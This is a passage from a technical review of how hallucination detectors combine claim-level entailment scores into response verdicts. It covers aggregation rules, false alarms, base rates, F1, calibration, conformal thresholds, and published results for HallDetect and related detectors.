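|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallDetect's cutoff | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average risk | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Share of failed claims (S ≤ 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of S, floor 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of soundness | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Power mean, p = −10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
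| Worst claim | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Cutoff at S ≤ −0.5, otherwise average risk | 0.03 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Count of failed claims | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The average puts the four in a sensible order, with D as the worst, then B, C and A. But with a threshold of 0.5 it passes all of them, including D, where half the claims contradict the source. Six of the ten claims would have to fail at −0.68 before the average reached 0.5. Lowering the threshold helps, but the right value depends on the length of the response. If one claim out of n is at −0.68 and the rest are at 0.95, the average is

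0.025 + 0.815 / n

A threshold of 0.1 therefore flags such a response if it has ten claims and passes it if it has eleven.

Many small doubts can also outweigh one serious error in an average. Five claims at −0.01 and five at 0.95 have an average risk of 0.27, more than twice B's. If the five doubtful claims are harmless remarks that the source doesn't mention, a reviewer who sorts by the average will read them before the contradiction in B.

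With the worst-claim rule, length doesn't matter in this way, and the threshold becomes useful again. At 0.5 the rule flags C by a margin of 0.005, but at 0.6 it passes C and still flags B and D. No threshold can do that with HallDetect's scores. However, B and D tie under the worst-claim rule. Real claim scores rarely match exactly, so the detector would usually rank one above the other, but without considering how many errors each contains. If the bad claim in B were at −0.69 instead of −0.68, B would rank above D, which has five times as many errors.

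The share and the count separate D from B, but not B from C. They can also rank responses of different lengths in opposite orders. A thirty-claim report with two failures has a higher count than a three-claim answer with one failure, but a much lower share.

The harmonic mean (p = −1) does well on these four responses. It puts D well above B and B well above C, and a threshold of 0.3 flags only D and B. At p = −10 the order is the same, but B and D are just 0.03 apart. Four invented responses aren't enough to determine which exponent is best, so a designer would have to choose it using human-labelled responses.

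The floor in the geometric mean is just as arbitrary, and changing it can change the verdict. At a threshold of 0.5, B passes with a score of 0.40 when the floor is 0.01, but the detector flags it with a score of 0.52 when the floor is 0.001. B and C tie in both cases because the failed claim in each scores below both floors.

Moving the cutoff to −0.5 removes C from the saturated group, leaving B and D. The group should then be smaller and contain fewer false alarms, because Steen and colleagues found that texts with clear contradictions were nearly always unfaithful. A designer can sort the tied responses by a second score. Sorting by the average puts D before B without changing either verdict. With HallDetect's original cutoff, sorting the same way gives the order D, B, C.

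Saturation also affects scores for whole models. If an old model makes five errors in every response and a new one makes one, both have an average HallDetect score of 1, so the score doesn't show the improvement. An average over claims would show it, and there are two ways to compute one. *DisasterVLG* (2026), a study of models that interpret disaster scenes, reports both. Its main score is a mean over responses, with each response weighted equally. It also pools the claims from all responses and reports what fraction match the reference, contradict it or add something to it. Pooling gives longer responses more weight. If one response has two claims, another has eighteen, and each has one failed claim, the mean failure rate per response is 28%, while the pooled rate is 10%.

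A graded formula can still produce scores that bunch together or rank responses incorrectly. In *HalluScan*, the judge's scores, based on the share of supported claims, were nearly the same for every answer and only slightly higher for correct answers than for false ones. The entailment detector, which averages claim scores, had an AUROC of 0.77 on one small model's answers to science questions and 0.33 on another's, where 0.5 is chance. These two figures are unreliable because about 93% of the answers in that domain were false, leaving only three or four correct answers per model on average. But they show that averaging poor claim scores can produce a poor ranking.

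### What published comparisons found

The claim at −0.68 in response B may be a real contradiction, or the entailment model may have made a mistake. No aggregation rule can tell which, because the claim scores are the same in both cases. The rule only determines how much weight a single bad score gets. If one claim in A drops to −0.68, the average rises by 0.08 and the worst-claim score by 0.81, whether the error is in the claim or in the model's scoring. The best rule should therefore depend on how reliable the individual scores are, and several studies give some evidence on this.

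The clearest support for the worst-claim rule comes from mathematics. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models to score each step of a solution for validity, meaning that it has no mistakes in calculation or logic. They tested seven such evaluators on 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contained at least one wrong step. They report that using the lowest validity score in a solution worked much better than using the ordinary average or the geometric mean.

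The margin is probably smaller than the paper reports. In the table comparing the rules, the figures for the minimum are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a different task, finding the wrong step within a solution. The figures for the ordinary average are identical to those for another definition of validity. Both look like copying errors. With the correct figures for whole solutions, which appear in the paper's main results, the minimum's average lead over the geometric mean shrinks from 4.9 points of AUROC to 2.4, and one evaluator does slightly better with the geometric mean. The paper gives no valid figures for the ordinary average.

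Xia and colleagues also scored 300 other solutions for redundancy, meaning steps that are correct but don't help solve the problem. Half of the solutions had redundant steps. On this task, both averages beat the score of the most redundant step for all seven evaluators, by a little over one point on average. Xia and colleagues suggest that the redundancy scores were less accurate and that averaging reduced the noise. The validity results don't fit this explanation well, because noise should have hurt the minimum most with the weakest evaluator, yet its lead was largest there, at 6 points. It had almost no lead with the two strongest. Another possible reason is that redundancy builds up over several steps, while one wrong step makes a solution invalid. With samples this small, a difference of a point or two may also be due to chance.

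In an early comparison for source-based detection, Laban and colleagues tried the minimum, mean and maximum at two steps of their simpler detector. The best combination took the maximum over the evidence for each summary sentence, then averaged the sentence scores to score the summary. Summary checking is closer to HallDetect's task than mathematics is, but this detector used only support probabilities. A sentence that merely lacked support could therefore score as badly as a contradicted one, which makes the minimum less informative.

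The worst-claim rule did badly in a small test on company documents. In *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, Cheung (2025) used more than 100 questions about a retailer's employee handbook, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. Two small language models estimated the probability that each sentence was correct, and Cheung combined the sentence scores in several ways. F1 here measures how well the detector identifies correct answers rather than hallucinations.

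The harmonic mean was best at telling correct answers from partly correct ones, with an F1 of 0.81. The minimum was worst, with 0.66, which is no better than the 0.67 a detector would get by accepting every answer, since each question has one answer of each kind. The maximum was best at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with 0.99. A wrong answer has no good sentence, so even its highest sentence score is low, but a partly correct answer has at least one good sentence, which raises its maximum.

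Cheung's result for the harmonic mean needs some caution. The detector standardises the sentence scores by subtracting each model's mean, so many are negative, and a harmonic mean requires positive numbers. Cheung adjusts the non-positive scores without explaining how, and the adjustment may act as a floor. Cheung also chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each rule, which favours every rule compared with a threshold fixed in advance.

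The study by Alshehri and colleagues shows the trade-off most directly, though in image search. A query with "and" resembles a strict standard for a response because the image must meet every condition. They varied the exponent for "and" and measured accuracy on two benchmarks, one with short template captions such as "no bicycle" and two options to choose from, and one with more natural language and four options.

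| Rule for "and" | Template captions | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 87.5% | 56.1% |
| Power mean, p = −10 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 85.5% | 60.3% |
| Power mean, p = −0.5 | 84.9% | 60.7% |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 83.4% | 61.7% |

As the rules became stricter, results improved steadily on the templates and worsened steadily on natural language. The minimum row also has a stricter rule for "or", so the comparison isn't perfect. Alshehri and colleagues chose p = −1 as a compromise, and argue that a softer rule copes better with noise in the scores. They also tried multiplying the scores, which gave 86.8% on the templates but only 47.8% on natural language, the lowest figure of all. Every additional condition lowers a product, even a condition that the image meets. Multiplying the soundness of the ten claims in response A would raise its score from 0.03 to 0.22.

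Another compromise is to smooth the scores a little and then take the worst. The detector in *Lowest Span Confidence* does this with its pairs of neighbouring words. On four collections of questions, with answers from four models, it beat an average over the whole answer in 15 of 16 cases. It beat the unsmoothed minimum, which is the score of the single least confident token (a word or part of a word), in 12 or 13 of the 16, depending on how the answers were marked. The unsmoothed minimum beat the whole-answer average in 14. In this test, the main improvement came from not averaging over the whole answer, and smoothing usually added something. A similar rule for claims would average the two highest risks in a response. It would give 0.03, 0.43, 0.27 and 0.84 for A to D, which separates all four. But the benefit may not carry over to claims, because words in a sentence share a context, while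 a response's two worst claims may be unrelated.

*OpenHalDet* seems to allow a further comparison because it includes two versions of SelfCheckGPT. One uses the maximum contradiction described above, and the other measures how closely each sentence resembles the extra answers and averages over sentences. The maximum version had the higher AUROC for all four models on RAGTruth, by 1 to 16 points, but the averaging version scored higher for all four on theorem-based reasoning, by 6 to 21 points.

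These differences cannot be credited to aggregation alone, because the two versions also use different signals. The summarisation test shows how much the signal can matter. The benchmark asks for one-sentence summaries, so the maximum and the average are the same number, but the contradiction version did better for all four models, by 2 to 9 points. A clean test would apply several aggregation rules to the same claim scores. HallDetect already computes those scores for every response, so this would need no further model runs, but Oukelmoun and colleagues report results only for the cutoff.

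## How false alarms and misses add up over many claims

An "any error" rule flags a response if even one claim fails, so a longer response gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. HallDetect comes close to this rule for responses with eight or more claims.

### More claims, more false alarms

Suppose a checker wrongly fails each sound claim with probability a. It passes a sound claim with probability 1 − a and, if its mistakes are independent, passes all n claims of a faithful response with probability (1 − a)^n. The rule therefore flags a faithful response with probability

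1 − (1 − a)^n

| Sound claims wrongly failed (a) | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

If a checker wrongly fails 2% of sound claims, a rule that flags a response when any claim fails will flag a third of faithful responses with 20 claims. To keep that share at 5% for ten-claim responses, the checker could wrongly fail only about one sound claim in 200.

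When n × a is small, the result is close to n × a. Splitting the same text into twice as many claims therefore nearly doubles the false alarms, unless the smaller claims are easier to check.

Averaging over claims makes false alarms much rarer. With a = 0.05, the share of failed claims in a faithful ten-claim response reaches 0.5 only if at least five sound claims fail, which has a probability below 1 in 10,000. As before, though, the same threshold can pass a response with several real contradictions.

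### When mistakes come together

Mistakes are rarely independent. If the splitter leaves a pronoun unresolved or the search misses the right passage, several claims can fail together. With a = 0.05 and ten claims, the false-alarm rate could in principle be anywhere from 5%, if all ten claims always fail together, to 50%, if no two ever do. Suppose the checker makes no mistakes on the easier half of faithful responses and wrongly fails 10% of the claims in the other half. The average error rate per claim is still 5%, but the rule flags 33% of faithful responses instead of 40%.

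Real hallucinations cluster too. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, counted them in the answers of eight systems that look up legal texts before answering. On EU data protection law, the system with the lowest share of hallucinated claims averaged 17.9 claims per answer. On average, 1.5% of the claims in an answer were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one. The system made 51 hallucinated claims, which appeared in 30 of its 149 answers. If those claims had been scattered at random over answers of equal length, about 29% of the answers would have contained at least one. On Luxembourg civil law, the worst system made 154 hallucinated claims, which appeared in 46% of its answers, compared with about 63% if they had been scattered at random. Unequal answer lengths explain some of the difference, and clustering probably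 explains most of the rest. This clustering helps a strict rule, because the checker has several chances to catch a bad claim when a response contains several.

A checker can also raise more false alarms when a false claim is present. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a detector for false claims by AI agents that help run energy networks, with a threshold set to flag 5% of sound claims. The detector flagged 5.07% of sound claims in periods without false claims, but 16.74% of those that shared a time step with a false one.

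### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Now suppose that k of the n claims are bad, and that the checker catches each of these with probability b. The response passes only if the checker misses all k bad claims and also passes all n − k sound ones. The rule's recall is therefore

1 − (1 − b)^k × (1 − a)^(n−k)

When one of a response's ten claims is bad, b = 0.7 and a = 0.05, recall is 0.81. The checker catches the bad claim with probability 0.70. The other 0.11 is the probability that it misses the bad claim but the rule still flags the response because at least one sound claim failed.

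| Claims, one of them bad | Recall | Part of recall due only to sound claims | Faithful responses of the same length flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 64% |

Recall rises with length even though the checker is no better at finding the bad claim, because a longer response contains more supported claims that the checker can flag by mistake. Tests that use one label per response count these flags as correct whenever the response contains an error elsewhere. This does no harm to a user who discards every flagged response. But a reviewer who looks up the flagged claim will find that the source supports it, and may clear the response with the real error still in it.

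The effect is stronger if sound claims are flagged more often when they appear near a false one. If each of the nine sound claims is flagged at *GridAnchor*'s rate of 16.74% instead of 5%, recall rises to 0.94, including 0.24 from messages in which only sound claims were flagged. In *GridAnchor*'s tests, the flags were far less precise at locating a false claim than at detecting that a message contained one.

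False alarms add almost nothing to recall when a response has several bad claims. If three of its ten claims are bad, the checker catches at least one of them 97% of the time, and responses flagged only because of false alarms account for less than 0.01 of recall.

A designer could also require two failed claims before flagging a response. In the ten-claim example, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 40% to 9%. But recall for a response with one bad claim drops from 0.81 to 0.28, and the detector can flag such a response only if it also wrongly fails a sound claim.

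### The same detector at different base rates

Precision falls with the base rate, as in the earlier example of 100 responses. In general, if p is the base rate, R the recall and F the share of faithful responses that the detector flags, then

precision = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The ten-claim example has R = 0.81 and F = 0.40, assuming every hallucinated response has exactly one bad claim. The last column of this table gives the F1 of a program that flags every response.

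| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

R is about twice F, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that a response is hallucinated. At a base rate of 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1. At 20%, they go from 1:4 to 1:2, so two out of three flags are false alarms.

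A real detector, GPT-5.1, had almost the same error rates in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. Hallucination here means a false or fabricated reference, not a conflict with a source text. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41% of the good ones. In the main test set, where 54.2% of references are bad, its precision is 0.71. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 0.04, or 24 false alarms for every real catch. Low base rates are realistic in this field. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, found fabricated references in 53 of them.

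*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured such a drop for a detector outside this field. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 in two collections where 100% and 82% of the items were actually positive, but it was only 0.183 in a third where 10.5% were. With a false-alarm rate of 36%, the formula above predicted 0.177 for the third collection. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two would have overestimated its precision in the third by a factor of about five.

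### What F1 rewards

A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate. Its F1 is therefore

2p / (1 + p)

If 80% of responses are hallucinated, a program that flags every response without checking the source has an F1 of 0.89. The ten-claim detector has an F1 of only 0.85, even though it passes 60% of faithful responses, because F1 gives no direct credit for passing them. Extra false alarms lower precision, but precision can't fall far when most responses are hallucinated.

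Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging every item, whatever the base rate. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are hallucinated and a detector flags responses at random. Its expected F1 is 0.20 if it flags 20, 0.29 if it flags 50 and 0.33 if it flags all 100.

They also showed that if a detector gives correct probabilities, the threshold with the highest F1 is half of that F1. A weaker detector therefore needs a lower threshold. If its best F1 is 0.6, for example, it should flag everything above 0.3. Whether a response gets flagged also depends on the others in the batch. A response with a 10% probability of hallucination may be worth flagging if that is the highest probability in the batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 50%, the best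 F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is 0.33, so the same response is not flagged.

F1 at a single threshold therefore favours detectors that flag nearly everything, especially in collections with many hallucinations. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed threshold may inflate HallDetect's score in this way. In Kim and colleagues' main test set, flagging every reference would give an F1 of 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.63 because it missed about half of the bad references, although it wrongly flagged just 5% of the good ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.73 despite wrongly flagging 70% of good references. Gemini would be far more useful to a conference organiser who has to check each flag by hand, because if 2% of references were bad, its precision would be 0.16, against 0.03 for DeepSeek.

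Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, because a detector that flags everything scores 50% at any base rate, but it can hide whether a detector's mistakes are mostly misses or false alarms. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with cheaper models that only choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each. On 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and one of the cheaper models, pplx, both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the rest, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

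Whether GPT-6 Sol or pplx is better depends on the base rate of hallucination and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. At RAGTruth's base rate of about 35%, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are then equivalent to 394 false alarms per 1,000 responses, and pplx's to 1,123. At a base rate of 5%, pplx does better, with 188 against 303 for GPT-6 Sol, because many more responses are faithful and GPT-6 Sol wrongly flags those more often.

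### A threshold from the costs

If a detector gives each response a probability q of being hallucinated, costs determine the threshold directly. Passing the response has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss). Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is at least as cheap when

q ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. This threshold doesn't depend on the other responses in the batch, unlike the one that maximises F1.

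Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general form in which correct decisions can also have a cost. This matters if a flag sends the response to a human reviewer, because the review takes the same time whether or not it finds an error. A review is then worthwhile if q is at least the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. With a ratio of one to ten, the threshold is 0.10 instead of 0.09. Elkan warns that it is easy to assign contradictory costs. His example is a well-known loan dataset that assigns a cost to refusing good borrowers but none to refusing bad ones, even though the bank lends nothing and has the same cash flow in both cases.

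The same reasoning applies to a whole response. If each of ten claims has a 2% probability of being wrong, independently of the others, the response has an 18% probability of containing at least one error. With a threshold of 0.09, the detector should flag the response even though each claim's probability is below the threshold.

### Calibrated probabilities and the option to abstain

All of this requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 20% of the responses given a probability of 0.2 are hallucinated. A saturated score doesn't provide them. In the earlier example, 36 of the 60 responses that scored exactly 1 were hallucinated, so a designer can correct their probability to 0.60, but all 60 then get the same value. Suppose flagged responses are deleted automatically, and the relative harm of false alarms and misses calls for a threshold of 0.7. None of the 60 would be deleted, even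 though the hallucinated share among the 25 with two or more failed claims was 0.80, which is above the threshold.

Probabilities from current language models need correction too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, which covered five types of error, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and these verdicts included 69% of its errors. Its average confidence was 16 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Four of the cheaper models were overconfident by only 4 to 12 points. Among the cheaper models, differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while differences between models explained only 15%, so a correction that works on one dataset may fail on another.

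In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) propose scoring, calibrating and then choosing a threshold. Calibration can be right on average and still wrong for particular kinds of question, so they sort the inputs into overlapping groups and repeatedly correct the group with the largest error until every group is within a set tolerance. This takes many labelled examples, and they used 80% of each dataset for it.

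If only the base rate changes, a designer can adjust the probabilities without new labels. Elkan derives the adjustment, which amounts to multiplying the odds of hallucination by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, a probability of 0.60 in a collection where half the responses are hallucinated becomes 0.14 in one where a tenth are. The adjustment assumes that hallucinated responses look the same in both collections, and that faithful responses do too.

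*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) describes a detector with built-in calibration. The detector runs two entailment models on matching pieces of the source and the response, and takes the highest and average probabilities. A small trained classifier combines these with text length and word overlap. A curve fitted to labelled examples then converts the classifier's score into a probability. The curve is S-shaped for question answering (Platt scaling) and a step function that never decreases for summaries and dialogue (isotonic regression).

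On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated and correct texts, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was about 0.01. This is probably optimistic, because Goswami and Kurra seem to have fitted the curves to the same predictions they used to measure the gap.

HALT-RAG's threshold was the one with the highest F1 among those that kept precision at 0.70 or more. For summaries this was 0.377, close to half of the F1 of 0.776, as Lipton and colleagues' result predicts. Using this threshold amounts to treating a miss as only 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The precision of 0.71 holds only at the benchmark's base rate. The published figures imply that half the summaries were hallucinated and that HALT-RAG flagged 34% of the faithful ones. If 20% were hallucinated, precision would be 0.38.

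HALT-RAG can also abstain when its confidence is low, but someone then has to read those cases. Abstaining on the least certain cases, about 10% of the total, raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 for summaries and from 0.71 to 0.78 for dialogue. The published F1 scores imply that recall on the remaining cases fell from 0.85 to 0.77 for summaries and from 0.78 to 0.67 for dialogue.

A detector can also use expected losses to decide when to abstain and send a response to human review. Suppose a flag blocks the response automatically, and the losses are 1 for wrongly blocking a response, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for a human review. Review then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a hallucination is between 0.05 and 0.5. The detector should pass the response below that range and block it above.

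### Thresholds that guarantee a miss rate

A designer who can't get reliable probabilities can still choose a threshold that limits the miss rate. The detector scores a set of responses that people have labelled as hallucinated, and the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 99 responses and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new hallucinated response is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

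A conformal threshold chosen from labelled hallucinated responses guarantees a limit on the miss rate, even if the score is poor. The guarantee requires new hallucinated responses to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. It doesn't limit false alarms, because faithful responses aren't used to choose the threshold.

*The Semantic Illusion* measured how many false alarms this guarantee produces when the permitted miss rate is 5%. Its detector uses the worst-sentence score described earlier, the response's distance from the source in meaning, and the share of words with no close match in the source.

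| Collection | Source of the hallucinations | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The guarantee held to within half a point in all four collections. But on HaluEval, the detector flagged every faithful response and still missed some hallucinated ones, so flagging everything would have been better. Hallucinated answers there scored 0.33 on average and correct ones 0.30, and no threshold can separate groups that overlap so much. Allowing a miss rate of 20% lowered the false-alarm rate only to 90%. The swapped answers were easy to detect because they had little to do with the source, so they are a poor guide to performance on errors models make on their own.

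The figure for WikiBio is the least certain because it rests on fewer than 20 faithful biographies; 92% of the 238 were hallucinated. The RAGTruth test had 65 faithful responses, and the 95% confidence interval for its figure runs from 77% to 95%.

Better scores reduce false alarms. On HaluEval, a pair of entailment models modelled on HALT-RAG had a false-alarm rate of 57% at a recall of 93%. This is weak evidence about HALT-RAG itself, because Goswami and Kurra's question-answering results on the same benchmark imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% at a recall of 97%. Their trained classifier or a different selection of examples may explain the gap. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, had a false-alarm rate of 7%, but it caught 67% of the hallucinated answers and had no guaranteed miss rate. With its threshold loosened to a similar recall, the original detector still had a false-alarm rate of about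 78%.

Conformal methods can also remove doubtful claims instead of flagging the whole response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a version that finds, for each labelled response, the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are correct. It then picks a threshold high enough for a chosen share of the responses, such as 90%. Because the method calibrates on whole responses, its guarantee accounts for errors adding up over many claims, without assuming that the errors are independent.

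Strict settings also remove content. Many answers ended up empty or nearly so, and an empty answer counts as correct. Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, found the same trade-off with GPT-6 Luna in a system that decides when to search for more evidence. Stricter targets made the remaining answers better supported, but left fewer claims and more empty answers.

The guarantee also depends on the calibration data. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by a different model, the share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought it back to the target, but produced many more empty answers. *GridAnchor* also used a conformal threshold, but to limit false alarms instead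 of misses. Its guarantee failed for sound claims next to false ones because those sound claims weren't exchangeable with the claims used for calibration.

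## What detectors with an "any error" rule achieve in tests

In published tests, detectors that fail a response for any bad claim catch most hallucinated responses, often more than 90% of them. They also flag a large share of faithful responses, and some of their F1 scores are little better than those from flagging every response. Mistaken verdicts on individual claims may explain these false alarms. In two audits, about half or more of the claims that a verifier rejected were not hallucinations according to human labels.

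### HallDetect on four datasets

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on news summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM), dialogue summaries (TofuEval), falsified summaries (FalseSum) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). They compared three small language models for extracting claims, each compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit on a consumer graphics card, and used the same entailment model throughout. Each result comes from a single run with the threshold at 0.5. The cells show precision, recall and F1, in that order.

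| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | 0.627 / 0.970 / 0.762 | 0.580 / 1.000 / 0.734 | 0.643 / 0.961 / 0.771 |
| TofuEval | 0.224 / 0.944 / 0.362 | 0.212 / 0.947 / 0.346 | 0.209 / 0.818 / 0.333 |
| FalseSum | 0.623 / 0.864 / 0.724 | 0.533 / 0.930 / 0.678 | 0.593 / 0.952 / 0.731 |
| PubMedQA | 0.305 / 0.893 / 0.455 | 0.512 / 0.977 / 0.672 | 0.467 / 0.980 / 0.632 |

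Recall is high in almost every test, but precision never reaches 0.65. On TofuEval, nearly four out of five flags are false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues call HallDetect's advantage on TofuEval modest and do not consider it sufficient for practical use.

For comparison, Oukelmoun and colleagues ran the same entailment model once on the whole article and the whole summary, and used 1 minus the support probability as the score. On QAGS-CNN/DM, this check had a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.517. Their explanation is that one wrong detail gets lost among correct statements when the model reads everything at once. That is plausible, but HallDetect both splits the summary into claims and cuts the article into windows, and they acknowledge that their tests can't separate the effects of these two changes.

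FalseSum's summaries are single sentences, and HallDetect extracts at most four claims per sentence, so splitting summaries into claims can help less there. The whole-article check still had a recall of only 0.392 on FalseSum, at a precision of 0.571. HallDetect caught more than twice as many false summaries at about the same precision, and the windows may well account for most of that improvement.

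The other baselines were weaker on most datasets. One, modelled on SelfCheckGPT, generated five alternative summaries and measured how far their meaning differed from the original's. On QAGS-CNN/DM it flagged nearly everything, with a recall of at least 0.983, and its F1 was 0.03 to 0.05 lower than HallDetect's. Asking a language model to reason step by step before giving a verdict produced an F1 of 0.589 with Gemma and 0.321 with Llama. On PubMedQA, measuring the distance in meaning between source and answer produced an F1 of 0.603, which is higher than HallDetect's with Mistral but lower than HallDetect's with the other two models.

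Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, a compact trained checker they consider its closest relative, and they call this comparison the most important next experiment. They also give no precision-recall curves. Their results therefore show that HallDetect usually beats generic methods on the same hardware at one threshold, but not how it compares with other specialised checkers.

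### How much better than flagging everything?

The baseline for HallDetect's scores is the F1 from flagging everything, which depends on the base rate. Oukelmoun and colleagues don't report base rates or test set sizes, so the base rates have to come from the datasets themselves.

*TRUE* (2022), a benchmark of 11 datasets, lists 235 summaries for QAGS-CNN/DM, 48.1% of them consistent with their articles. The base rate of inconsistent summaries is therefore 51.9%, and flagging every summary gives an F1 of 0.68. HallDetect's F1 of 0.73 to 0.77 is only slightly better. At this base rate, its precision and recall imply that it flagged 58% to 78% of the consistent summaries, depending on the model. The whole-article check would have flagged only 11% of them.

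The whole-article check has slightly better balanced accuracy than HallDetect, at 70% compared with 61% to 69%, even though it misses half of the hallucinated summaries and is clearly worse by another common measure.

These estimates are approximate, because the test set can't have been exactly the 235 summaries in *TRUE*. That set has 122 hallucinated summaries, and catching 118 of them gives a recall of 0.967 while catching 119 gives 0.975, so the reported 0.970 is impossible with that set. HallDetect's lead over flagging everything doesn't depend on which summaries were in the test set. Precision divided by recall equals the number of hallucinated responses divided by the number of flags. A detector can't flag more responses than there are, so the base rate can't be higher than that ratio. The ratio for the SelfCheckGPT-style baseline, which flagged nearly everything, limits the base rate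 to no more than 54% to 58%, depending on the model. For each model, HallDetect's F1 is 0.02 to 0.05 above the highest F1 that flagging everything could have achieved.

The TofuEval results are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether HallDetect was tested on whole summaries or single sentences. For *TofuEval* (2024), Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues had professional linguists label each sentence of nearly 1,500 summaries of interviews and council meetings. About 38% of the summaries contained an error, but only about 19% of the sentences did. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe their labels as response-level, but they probably tested HallDetect on single sentences here, because its results with Llama imply a base rate of at most 22% (precision of 0.212 divided by recall of 0.947). At a base rate of 19%, flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for HallDetect.

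The test may also have been very small. All nine TofuEval figures in the table would result if HallDetect caught 17 of 18 hallucinated items with 76 flags (Mistral), 18 of 19 with 85 flags (Llama) and 9 of 11 with 43 flags (Gemma). Multiples of these counts would fit just as well. If the smallest counts are right, one more miss would lower recall by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the differences between the three models would mean nothing.

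Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, made the FalseSum data from sentences in human-written news summaries. They masked some of the words and trained a language model to fill the gaps with wrong details, either from elsewhere in the article or invented. Each original sentence is a faithful example and each altered one is a hallucinated example, so half of the collection is hallucinated and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. HallDetect scored 0.68 to 0.73. Its lowest score was with Llama, in a test where the SelfCheckGPT-style baseline's results imply that at most 47% of the items were hallucinated. Flagging everything in that test would give 0.64 or less, so HallDetect's margin was a little larger than a comparison with 0.67 suggests.

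The base rate of hallucinations in the PubMedQA test is unknown, because Oukelmoun and colleagues don't explain how they turned the dataset's labels into hallucination labels. *PubMedQA* (2019) has 1,000 expert-labelled questions about whether a medical finding holds, of which 55.2% are labelled "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". If "no" counted as hallucinated and the other labels as faithful, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.51, which is better than HallDetect with Mistral and worse than HallDetect with Llama or Gemma.

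### RT4CHART and the strictness of its judge

RT4CHART, the detector by Yu and colleagues, flags a response if any claim is contradicted or unsupported. A language-model judge, by default GPT-4o mini, compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence windows of the source. If any window contradicts the claim, the judge labels it contradicted, even if another window supports it. The judge then checks the claim against the full source and may change the label.

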